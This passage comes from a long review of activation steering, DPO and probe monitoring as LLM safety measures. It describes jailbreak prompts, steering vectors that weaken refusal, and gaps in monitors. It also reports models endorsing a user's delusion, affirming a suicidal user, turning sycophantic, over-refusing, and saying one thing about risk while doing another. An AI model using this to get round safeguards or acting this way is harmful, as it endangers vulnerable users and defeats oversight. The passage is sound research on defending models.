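where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and Guan and colleagues set β to 0.1. Before training, s and u are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the loss falls to 0.63. Only the changes relative to the original model count, so the model gains nothing by making both answers more likely.

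The simplest steering method in the test was contrastive activation addition (CAA), with the difference in means between safe and unsafe answers as its vector. Another used the direction of a probe. In flow-based steering, a small network u learns how to move activations from unsafe answers toward safe ones. It takes three steps of the form

h ← h + (0.7/3) × u(h, t)

where t marks the progress along the path. If u gave (−3, 0) everywhere, the steps would add up to (−2.1, 0), the same as adding a fixed vector. But u depends on the activation, so it can give different activations different pushes.

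Guan and colleagues then attacked each model with harmful requests from the StrongREJECT set, using two jailbreaks. AIM is a prompt to play an amoral character, and refusal suppression is an instruction to avoid the usual wording of a refusal. A judge model rated whether each answer gave usable help. Its ratings matched one author's on 98.6% of 624 answers, which is a much better check than many refusal studies have.

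Finally, they fine-tuned each model on 20,000 harmless instructions and repeated the attacks without redoing DPO or extracting new vectors. The table gives averages over the three models. Where there are two numbers, they are the results before and after this fine-tuning.

| Method | AIM attack success | Refusal suppression attack success | Safe questions refused | MMLU before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
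| Base model | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% | 65.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% | 65.3% |
| CAA | 40.7% → 73.9% | 29.1% → 39.8% | 21.7% → 16.4% | 66.3% |
| Probe | 40.9% → 73.5% | 28.9% → 39.1% | 20.3% → 16.4% | 65.7% |
| Flow | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% | 61.6% |

DPO stopped nearly all the attacks. Flow stopped about a quarter to a third of them, refused slightly more safe questions than DPO, and lowered the MMLU score more. The two fixed vectors had almost no effect.

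The results behind these averages vary widely between models. The smallest model accounts for most of the over-refusal. With DPO, it refused 69.2% of safe questions, compared with 47.6% for its base version, while the two larger models stayed within about two percentage points of their base versions. Flow's loss on MMLU also comes from the smallest model, whose score fell from 57.6% to 43.2%.

Harmless fine-tuning undid much of DPO's protection, although the fine-tuned DPO models were still safer on average than any of the steered ones. With DPO, AIM's success rate rose from 0% to 2.9% in Llama, but from 6.7% to 86.9% in the larger Qwen model. It rose from 23.3% to 96.2% in the untreated version of that Qwen model, so the fine-tuning made the model vulnerable with or without DPO.

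Steering did not reliably keep working after the update either. Flow still worked well in Llama, where AIM success fell from 15.3% to 9.9%, but failed in the larger Qwen model, where AIM success rose from 11.8% to 92.7%. Guan and colleagues also tried an earlier layer in Llama, where AIM success was only 7.7% before the update but 71.2% after it. An operator may therefore have to choose the layer again after every update. Herbster and colleagues, however, found that an honesty direction from the original Llama model still worked after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Their fine-tuning, model and edit all differed from Guan and colleagues', so it isn't clear which difference matters.

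One set of results for flow looks like an error. In the smallest model, flow's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a coding test are identical to three digits before and after fine-tuning, although the base model's GSM8K score fell from 61.5% to 41.0%. Flow may have preserved the model's arithmetic, but three exact matches suggest that the same run was counted twice.

### Why the fixed vectors failed

The poor results for CAA and the probe are weaker evidence about fixed vectors in general than they appear to be in the table. Guan and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1 and added it at strength 1. These models' activations are usually much longer than that, so the added vectors were tiny by comparison.

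Stronger steering didn't solve the problem. In a separate test with strengths of up to 4, CAA did best in the smallest model, where attack success fell from 60.6% to 51.4%. Steering Llama at layer 16 made it less safe. Attack success rose from 38.8% without steering to 61.8% at strength 4, and refusals of safe questions fell from 11.5% to 2%, so the vector was evidently making the model more willing to answer anything.

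The training data may explain this result. The vector comes from the last token of finished answers, and a safe answer may give harmless help instead of refusing. The difference between safe and unsafe answers would then contain little about the decision to refuse. By contrast, Sheng and colleagues stopped every attack on the same Llama model with a vector made for refusal, though the model also refused nearly all safe questions. Both teams added one fixed vector, so the vector's source and strength must explain much of the difference in results.

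Using the same data for every method is fair in one sense, but preference pairs are the natural training data for DPO and not a steering researcher's first choice. The test also leaves out CAST and AlphaSteer, which balance safety and over-refusal much better than a fixed vector does, and has no prompting baseline. It supports the claim that DPO makes better use of preference pairs, but doesn't show that DPO beats the best available steering.

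DPO also generalized better across types of harm. Guan and colleagues trained each method on cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity and tested it on the others. Training DPO on one domain usually improved general safety, while the fixed vectors sometimes reduced it. Flow worked best when trained on general safety data and tested on a specific domain.

### How many examples each method needs

Steering might still be better when examples are scarce. Guan and colleagues tested this on the smallest model with refusal suppression, an attack that succeeded 34.9% of the time without a defense. The table shows the attack's success rate with different numbers of filtered pairs, each with one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe answer.

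| Training pairs | DPO | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 31.8% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

Flow was ahead with up to 500 pairs, by at most about six points, but hardly improved with more. CAA and the probe stayed between 34% and 35.3% at every dataset size. Data quality also mattered for DPO. Attack success was still 9.9% with all 63,094 pairs from the unfiltered set, compared with 0.3% with the much smaller filtered set.

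Even flow's small lead may come from the training schedule. For this model, DPO went through the data twice in batches of 256, so 200 pairs allowed only about two updates of the weights. Flow went through the data ten times in batches of 4 to 8, for hundreds of updates. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that, because they fixed each method's schedule, larger data sets generally also meant more training. With smaller batches and more passes, DPO might match flow at 200 pairs, or it might overfit. Without that test, the result is weak evidence that steering needs less data.

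With 200 pairs, more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. The better argument for steering when data is scarce is that some steering methods need almost none. Shone and Dunlap's neuron-based method requires no labeled examples, but it has not been tested against the same jailbreaks.

### Reading activations instead of changing them

The same study compared two kinds of monitor, which read an answer and raise an alarm if it is harmful. Probes read the model's activations, and text monitors are separate language models that read the conversation. The best probe for catching harm while the model is still writing gives each token a linear score, averages the scores over every run of 16 tokens, and keeps the highest average:

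alarm score = max over runs of (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

Averaging keeps one odd token from triggering a detection, and taking the maximum keeps a short harmful passage from being missed in a long, otherwise harmless answer.

Guan and colleagues tested the monitors on 829 answers that Qwen2.5-32B wrote under the two jailbreaks. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful answer higher than a random safe one. The other columns describe alarms the monitors raised while the model was still writing its answer.

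| Monitor | Ranking score | Harmful answers caught | Typical position of first alarm | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 16-token average | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% of the way in | 1.7% |
| Probe, whole-answer average | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Fine-tuned 7B text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B text monitor | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

Both text monitors judged finished answers slightly better than the probes did. Qwen3Guard, which is built to check text as it arrives, also gave the earliest warnings. The 16-token probe caught nearly as many harmful answers with fewer false alarms. Guan and colleagues measured where the alarm occurred in each answer but not where the harmful part was, so an early alarm did not necessarily come before the harm.

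The probe needs only a few extra operations per token because the model has already computed its activations, while a text monitor has to run a whole language model. Guan and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the probe. The probe has this advantage only when it reads the activations of the model that is writing the answer.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) had earlier reported even better results for probes. Its probes, which read the activations of small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, beat GPT-4o and similar models on most of the tasks tested. But those larger models were only prompted to detect the concept, while Guan and colleagues trained their text monitors to do so. The comparison with trained monitors is the one that matters to a company choosing a monitor.

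### Blocking what DPO lets through

Guan and colleagues tried three responses when the 16-token probe flagged an answer from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They blocked the answer and substituted a refusal, asked the model to rewrite the answer safely, or ran the model again with stronger flow steering.

Blocking worked best overall. After the harmless fine-tuning, the two jailbreaks succeeded against the DPO model 50% of the time on average. Blocking cut this to 4.2%, slightly below the 5.8% measured before the fine-tuning, while refusals of safe questions rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Rewriting cut jailbreak success by the same amount, with 12% of safe questions refused, but its results depended more on the model.

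Blocking cut the attack success rate for the flow-steered model from 63.9% to 5.6%. This was close to the result with DPO, although the two models' rates were 14 points apart before blocking, so the choice between DPO and flow made little difference once the probe was checking every answer. Responding to the probe's alarms with stronger steering was unreliable, and at some alarm thresholds it made attacks more successful.

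The probe's main advantage is that it needs little extra compute, but Guan and colleagues lost this by feeding each finished answer through the separate 32-billion-parameter model to get activations for the probe. A text monitor could do the same job, and the ones they tried also reduced attack success when used to trigger blocking. Keeping the extra compute low would require a probe trained on the 14-billion-parameter model's own activations. The attackers also didn't know about the probe, so they had no reason to look for harmful answers that it would miss.

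### Where steering keeps an advantage

A steering vector is small and easy to replace. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B it consists of 4,096 numbers, and computing it as a difference in means requires no training. The LoRA adapter that Guan and colleagues used for DPO on that model has about 42 million weights. An operator who discovers a new problem can build a vector, try it, and switch it off the same day. But an operator can also switch a LoRA adapter on and off without changing the original weights, so reversibility alone is not a strong reason to prefer steering. Flow, the only steering method that was competitive with DPO in Guan and colleagues' test, is larger than the adapter, with roughly 50 million weights for Llama based on the dimensions they report.

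Steering is easier to defend as an addition to prompting and training than as a substitute. Its strength can change during an answer, as DSAS does for each token, which a prompt written in advance cannot do. Developers can also apply it to a model they have already prompted and trained as well as possible. None of these comparisons directly tests steering combined with these methods, so it is unclear how much protection it would add to a model with good DPO training and a good monitor.

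It matters less to researchers that steering works less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen value feature steering mainly as a way to check feature labels. A feature labeled "baseball" because it is active on baseball posts might track something else those posts share, such as American place names. If strengthening the feature makes the model write about baseball, the label is more likely to be right. A prompt about baseball could not test this.

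## Side effects on capability, fluency and other behaviour

At low strength, a steering vector usually has little visible effect. At moderate strength it produces the intended behavior, and at high strength the text becomes repetitive and then incoherent. For example, Qwen3-4B's refusals rose and then fell sharply as researchers increased the steering strength. An operator has to use moderate strength, where the text still reads well but other side effects may have begun.

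### How damage grows with strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how fast steering harms a model's predictions of ordinary text. They measured the harm by cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For a small strength α,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × (variance of M) × α²

As before, M measures how typical a token is of the concept. The variance is over possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small steering strength α therefore roughly quadruples the harm. The formula has no term proportional to α because the theory assumes that the unsteered model already predicts as well as it can, so a small change in any direction worsens its predictions very little.

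The earlier example of steering toward affection, with "the", "kind" and "love" as the possible next tokens, gives these numbers:

| Strength | Chance of "kind" or "love" | Perplexity relative to no steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 26% | 1.09 |
| 2 | 57% | 1.69 |
| 4 | 97% | 23 |

Real models followed the predicted curve at strengths near zero, but at very high strengths the harm leveled off. Models rescale activations before using them, so a large enough steering vector outweighs everything else. Adding 1,000 × (1, 0) to the activations (5, 4) and (1, 4) gives (1005, 4) and (1001, 4), which point in almost the same direction. The output then hardly depends on the prompt. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" when steering toward joy, and "cardiovascular" when steering toward medicine. If the most likely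 token barely changes from step to step, the model will tend to repeat itself. Sometimes that token was a punctuation mark, and the concept faded from the text.

Safety can deteriorate just as abruptly. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, and measured how often it complied with plain harmful requests. Averaged over the three traits, compliance barely changed at strength 0.5, rising by 0.4 percentage points, but it rose by 8.0 points at strength 1 and by 24.4 points at strength 1.5.

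Steering can damage longer text in other ways. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, and found that high steering strengths consistently caused repetition and invented facts. Prompting alone kept the summaries intact but gave weaker control. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favorite dad joke, which made the task easier because they could accommodate many topics. Editing activations still often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better.

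### Direction and length

Some of this damage may come from the length of the edited activation and not from the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva, whose probes found concepts almost entirely in an activation's direction, also tested what the length does. They added a factor β to the rotation formula:

h′ = βr(γv + √(1 − γ²)u)

As before, r is the activation's original length and γ is its new cosine with the concept direction v. Changing β does not change the angle. At γ = 0.7, which is strong steering, making activations 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered tasks (truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity) changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The 20% increase was the largest tested, so a larger one might have worked better.

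Ordinary addition lengthens activations by itself. If an activation starts out perpendicular to v, adding enough of v to reach a cosine of 0.7 makes it 1/√(1 − 0.49) = 1.4 times as long. For a cosine of 0.3, the factor is only 1.05. Rotation keeps the length fixed, so it has to shrink the part of the activation perpendicular to v, to 71% of its size at a cosine of 0.7. When Aparin and Gaintseva matched the two edits so that every token ended at the same angle to v, addition kept perplexity lower and MMLU scores higher at high strengths. The designers of rotation methods preserved the length partly to protect text quality, and this result counts against that reason.

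Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves less capacity for everything else the activation represents. That can't be the full explanation, because the concept has the same share of the rescaled copy that attention and MLPs read, whatever β is. Perhaps the later layers respond badly to an unusual direction, and their output changes a longer activation less. Nobody seems to have tested this. The experiments also steered only one layer per model, and restoring the original length after adding a fixed vector made little difference.

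### Changes in behavior nobody was steering

A model that becomes more flattering but stays fluent is harder to catch than one that produces broken text, so Siu and colleagues built SteeringSafety to look for such changes. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B toward one goal at a time: removing refusal, reducing one of two kinds of hallucination, or reducing one of two kinds of bias. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety, including reasoning, social behavior and moral judgment.

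Their five methods combine familiar parts. Two find a direction by difference in means and remove it by projection, though one sets the activation's component along that direction to its average on the contrasting prompts instead of to zero. The other three are CAA, adding a principal component at one layer, and adding principal components at many layers. For each method they searched for the best layer and, where needed, the best strength, and discarded settings that changed next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions too much.

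They summarize the side effects as

unintended change = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

over the datasets outside the target area. If two scores stay the same and a third moves by 12 points, the result is √(144/3), or about 7. Squaring treats improvements and losses alike, so a high value means that the model changed a lot, not necessarily that it got worse.

Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average. Social behavior and moral or political judgment changed most, by more than 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. Social behavior covers flattery, favoring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. One of these behaviors deteriorated by 76%, but that was the worst result among many combinations of method, model and test, so it's a poor estimate of what an operator should expect.

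Removing refusal caused the most consistent social damage. It made models more sycophantic and more inclined to keep users talking, and it lowered their scores on simple moral dilemmas by up to 26%. Few operators would remove refusal on purpose, so the results for hallucination matter more in practice. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text shifted Gemma politically to the left and Llama to the right. Steering Llama toward the same goal also left it partly jailbroken, more openly biased and worse at moral judgment, even when a gate applied the steering only to selected prompts.

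The reasoning scores stayed steady, whereas PaCE lowered a small Llama model's MMLU score by 6.3 points and flow-based steering lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by 14 points. The filter on next-token probabilities probably explains part of the difference. Without it, steering against refusal or hallucination worked better but often more than doubled the unintended change.

### Harmless traits that weaken refusal

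An operator who steers a model's personality may have no reason to test whether it still refuses harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested CAA vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They sent each steered model 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates.

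Without a jailbreak, most vectors changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, some vectors raised it by as much as 57% and others lowered it by as much as 50%. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 4% of harmful requests when unsteered, 42% when steered toward self-awareness, and 80% when the same steering was combined with a simple jailbreak.

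A trait's meaning poorly predicts the effect of steering toward it. Steering toward sycophancy generally made models comply more, as expected, but steering toward cooperation with other AI systems made them safer. Steering with a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also reduced attack success, but it sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

The vector's overlap with the refusal direction matters more. If refusal is (0, 1) and the vector for self-awareness is (3, −1), each unit of steering strength also lowers the activation's component along the refusal direction by 1. Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with the rate at which attack success changed as strength increased. Under one of the jailbreaks, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in this rate between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest,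 a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The relationship was steepest in the largest model. In that model, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 would raise attack success by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a perpendicular vector would, compared with about 4 points more in Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. But cosine doesn't measure vector length, and the method adds difference-in-means vectors without rescaling them. Activations are larger in some models than in others, so longer vectors may account for part of the trend.

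Even randomly chosen vectors can weaken a model's safeguards.

### Vectors that work on some prompts and reverse on others

Steering can also fail at its own goal, and an average can hide the failures. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, with one Llama model and one Qwen model. For each question they computed

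preference = score of the target answer − score of the other answer

at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, using the scores that the model turns into probabilities. They then fitted a straight line. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means that it has the opposite effect. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is a respectable 1, although the vector backfires half the time.

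In several datasets, steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. This negative slope doesn't always change the chosen answer, since the preference may stay on the same side of zero, but it means stronger steering will push the preference further in the wrong direction.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the training examples so that (A) and (B) were the target answer equally often, but this didn't make the model equally easy to steer toward both letters. The vectors worked better when the target was (B) in one dataset on corrigibility, and when it was (A) in one on self-awareness.

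Changing the instructions around the question usually weakened the steering effect without eliminating it. Vectors transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is inconvenient because people mostly want to use steering to produce behavior that a model doesn't normally show.

Better examples may not make steering much more reliable. Both models tended to be easy or hard to steer on the same datasets. When Braun compared vectors built from different types of prompt, datasets where steering was unreliable with one type tended to be unreliable with the others. Braun's explanation is that a single direction approximates some behaviors poorly. If so, the operator should use another method for those behaviors instead of collecting more pairs.

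### What a model reports and what it does

Asking a steered model about itself is a quick check that can mislead, as the risk-taking study by Kocielnik and colleagues shows. They had the models play two games, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward that a wrong move can destroy. They also gave the models two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks. They steered the models with the same vectors, at the same strengths, in the games and the questionnaires.

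Steering with any vector, even a random one, changes a model's behaviour a little, so the team compared each vector's effect with the effects of random vectors. They counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random effect. The table shows how often vectors from each source passed this test across combinations of method, model and game or questionnaire.

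| Source of the vector | Changed the games | Changed the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking or personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Descriptions of a risk-taker changed what the models said about themselves but not how they played. Vectors from a model's own choices did change how it played, but only 7% of that effect carried over to the other game, so they also captured little of a general appetite for risk.

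Task instructions seemed to change both. But an instruction to take risks is also an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible, so the vector may only be pushing the model toward large numbers. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions for such cues, the vectors kept only 32% of their effect on the games. The removal may also have taken out part of the real strategy, since taking more risk in these games means choosing larger numbers.

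Steering can push a model's self-reports and its actions in opposite directions. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that affected models' behavior in games with one that affected their answers to questionnaires. When the researchers reversed the second vector, models reported one attitude to risk and acted on the opposite one in 69% to 89% of combinations, depending on the model. A steered model's claim to be cautious is therefore very little evidence that it will act cautiously. The study covers only risk-taking in small models, and the researchers took answers from token probabilities instead of letting models work through a long task.

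### Reducing the side effects

Choosing the steering strength carefully is the easiest remedy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the highest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and hasn't collapsed onto a few tokens. Below that limit, the operator picks the strength that brings in most of the concept without raising cross-entropy by more than a set amount. This protects fluency, but it can't detect whether the model has started complying fluently with harmful requests.

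Steering fewer inputs reduces these side effects. In SteeringSafety, gating removed much of the unintended change caused by unfiltered steering against refusal and hallucination, with similar or better effects on the target. Gating did badly on bias because the test prompts resembled ordinary instructions, so the gate applied steering when it should not have. Herbster and colleagues got a similar benefit by steering only some tokens. Their method leaves tokens on the honest side of a boundary unchanged, and it moved activations toward honesty only about a third as far as a fixed vector did.

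Another way to reduce the loss of refusals is to project the refusal direction out of the steering vector, which turns (3, −1) into (3, 0) in the example above. Li and colleagues found that this shrank the changes in attack success by only about 15% to 25% in the models with more than 3 billion parameters. Most of the danger therefore remains, even though the overlap with the refusal direction predicts it very well. They think the vector may also overlap with other refusal directions, or later layers may recreate the part that was removed.

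Li and Kasneci therefore let an optimizer find the direction to remove. It searches for a unit vector d to project out of the steering vector so that the steered model is at least as likely to refuse harmful prompts as the unsteered one. It must also keep the intended effect close to the original and avoid new refusals of harmless prompts. When a candidate breaks either limit, the optimizer gives that limit more weight. The table shows average attack success over three traits and seven attack settings at strength 1.

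| Steering | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The new vectors had 88% to 113% of the intended effect on average, depending on the model. The protection also worked against three kinds of attack that were not used in the optimization. Refusals of tricky but harmless questions rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. Both limits were necessary. In a test on Llama, removing both raised false refusals by 50 points.

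Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is separable from the useful part. But projecting out a learned direction can also reverse part of the vector's effect. For example, suppose the second coordinate of the vector (3, −1) represents its push toward refusal. Removing the component along d = (0.32, −0.95) gives (2.4, 0.8), so a vector that pushed away from refusal now pushes toward it. Removing one freely chosen direction can turn a vector by up to 90 degrees, so the optimizer may be training a new vector rather than removing the harmful part of the old one. This could partly explain why both Qwen models ended up safer than without steering, but not completely, because subtracting the new vector also made them safer.

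The distinction may not matter to an operator, who would still have to run a separate optimization for each new vector, using harmful, harmless and trait-related prompts. The main tests also used the three traits that were easiest to steer.

### What an audit can miss

An audit finds only the changes it tests for. Siu and colleagues found the political shifts because their study of hallucination included political questions. A model that passes their tests in all nine areas could still have changed in an area they didn't test.

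Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a steered model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, its true rate of compliance on similar requests could still be about 3%, which would mean many harmful answers in a service with millions of users.

Results from one setup may not hold in another. In SteeringSafety, the side effects depended on the combination of method, model and goal, and no method was best in every case. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition causes these effects, but this has not been confirmed. Without a known cause, an audit of one vector is little help in predicting the side effects of another. The audits described here also cover only models of up to 32 billion parameters for refusal and 8 billion for the wider range of behaviours.

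Siu and colleagues compared steering methods only with one another, so their results can't show whether steering disturbs a model more than prompting or fine-tuning for the same goal would. Most of their tests also use short prompts, so they could miss a slight increase in flattery that is hard to notice in one answer but may still matter to someone who talks to the model for hours.

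## Tests on long conversations and commercial models

A model can become less safe during a long conversation even if nobody steers it or tries to trick it. In January 2026 Lu and colleagues studied how this happens and whether activation capping, their method of keeping readings along a direction within a set range, can prevent it.

### The Assistant Axis

Developers train a chat model to play one character, a helpful AI assistant, but the model has also learned from texts about countless other characters and can imitate them. Lu and colleagues looked for the difference between the assistant and everyone else in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, which they combined with the same 240 questions to get 1,200 answers.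 After a judge model filtered out answers that didn't express the role, they averaged the activations over the remaining ones. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers to the same questions, then computed

Assistant Axis = average activation as the assistant − average of the role vectors

For example, if the vectors for ghost, pirate and lawyer are (0, 5), (1, 0) and (2, 1), their average is (1, 2). Subtracting that from the assistant's vector, (4, 2), gives the axis (3, 0). The second entry cancels because the roles match the assistant there on average, even though they differ from one another.

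Any two averages differ, so the subtraction alone doesn't show that the axis matters to the model. Better evidence comes from a principal component analysis of the role vectors. In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the ordinary assistant was close to the evaluator and consultant end. This component had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer. The main difference between roles inside these models is therefore roughly how much they resemble the assistant. But all the persona components together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat answers. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the answers.

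Part of the axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues added the axis to two base models, which had not had this training, and prompted them to complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models then described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and religious callings less often.

Steering chat models away from the assistant persona made them adopt other identities more fully. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma often switched to mystical, poetic prose.

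Steering toward the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks, which tell a model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these jailbreaks drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. The steered models usually still discussed the topic but gave harmless advice. For example, when playing a violent environmental activist, Llama suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts with it.

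### How conversations drift

Lu and colleagues then had three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They gave these simulated users backstories and topics in four areas and ran 100 conversations in each area. A person checked that the transcripts seemed natural. Readings along the axis stayed in the assistant's normal range when the conversation was about coding or writing. They fell much further when a user talked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. This persona drift occurred in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

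The user's latest message seems to affect the model's reading more than any slow loss of stability does. Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into vectors that capture their meaning and used them to predict the model's next reading. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reading itself, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous one. So a conversation may drift largely because the user's messages become more emotional or more searching. The model can also influence the user's messages, since a simulated user responds to what the model has just written.

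Ordinary requests can return a model to its assistant persona. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen act as a broker of insider information. After the user asked for several plain explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, the reading returned to the normal range. In half of the runs, Qwen then refused to answer a question about obtaining a fake passport, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions.

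To test whether low readings lead to harmful answers, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, each in a separate conversation. The reading after the opening had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 (in absolute size) with the rate of harmful answers, so it accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate between openings. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end, but farther away they depended on the role. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A monitor that flagged every low reading would therefore flag a lot of harmless role-play.

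### What capping achieved

Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% at its best settings for Qwen and Llama. Anthropic, in its summary of the study, puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Capping at these settings caused no loss across four capability tests, which covered following precise instructions, general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised scores slightly, but the tests had only 171 to 1,400 questions each, so small gains could be noise and small losses could have gone unnoticed.

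If attacks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time without capping, as in the earlier test, a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 35% of the answers harmful.

Lu and colleagues chose those settings using the same measures they report. The effect on 1,100 jailbreak prompts is too large to be explained by luck alone, but the settings may work less well on other prompts. These prompts also suit the method because they work by changing the model's persona, and capping restricts such changes. An attack that hides a request in a cipher doesn't need a new persona, so this result is weak evidence of how well capping would work against the attacks used to test AlphaSteer.

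None of the four capability tests measures over-refusal or creative writing. Requests for a particular literary voice, which a novelist may want, were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant persona. Capping doesn't prevent all role-play. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

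### Replaying a conversation

Lu and colleagues also examined individual conversations that went wrong. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were discovering a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen at first hedged about whether it was conscious. The user kept insisting that there was more to it than pattern matching, and Qwen's reading along the Assistant Axis fell. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality." It later called the user a pioneer and dismissed a relative's concern.

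The researchers then replayed the conversation with capping, sending the same user messages. Qwen discussed AI consciousness in more measured terms, did not endorse the user's theory, and encouraged healthier behavior.

In a second conversation, a distressed user was becoming attached to Llama. The model responded cautiously at first but later claimed a special bond with the user. When the user wrote about wanting to leave the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea and failed to recognize an emergency. With capping, it gently suggested that the user also seek contact with other people, and later recognized the user's messages as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues claim only that the capped answers are clearly better than the originals, not that they are the best way to respond to someone at risk.

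Replaying fixed messages makes the two versions easy to compare, but it makes the conversation less realistic because the later messages were written in reply to a model that had been agreeing with the user. A real person who got a cautious answer might calm down, argue harder or leave for another chatbot, and the replay can't show which. Lu and colleagues say that using the old messages did not seriously disrupt the flow of the conversations. They also used the case studies to confirm their choice of settings, so the case studies illustrate the method but don't test it independently.

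Language models played the users in most of this work, and Lu and colleagues call for a study with people. None of the three target models was a frontier model, and none reasoned before answering, since the team had switched off Qwen's thinking mode. Capping might work differently in a reasoning model, where it would also affect the reasoning.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known case of steering in a commercial model is Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and let the public talk to the modified model on its website for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to describe the bridge.

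Anthropic called the edit "precise" and "surgical". It was precise in that it changed one feature, but the bridge then appeared in answers to most questions, including unrelated ones. That suited a demonstration, but a safety measure would have to leave unrelated answers alone. The demonstration showed that a company can serve a steered commercial model to the public, but it did not measure whether steering could make such a model safer.

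### Steering a commercial model against bias

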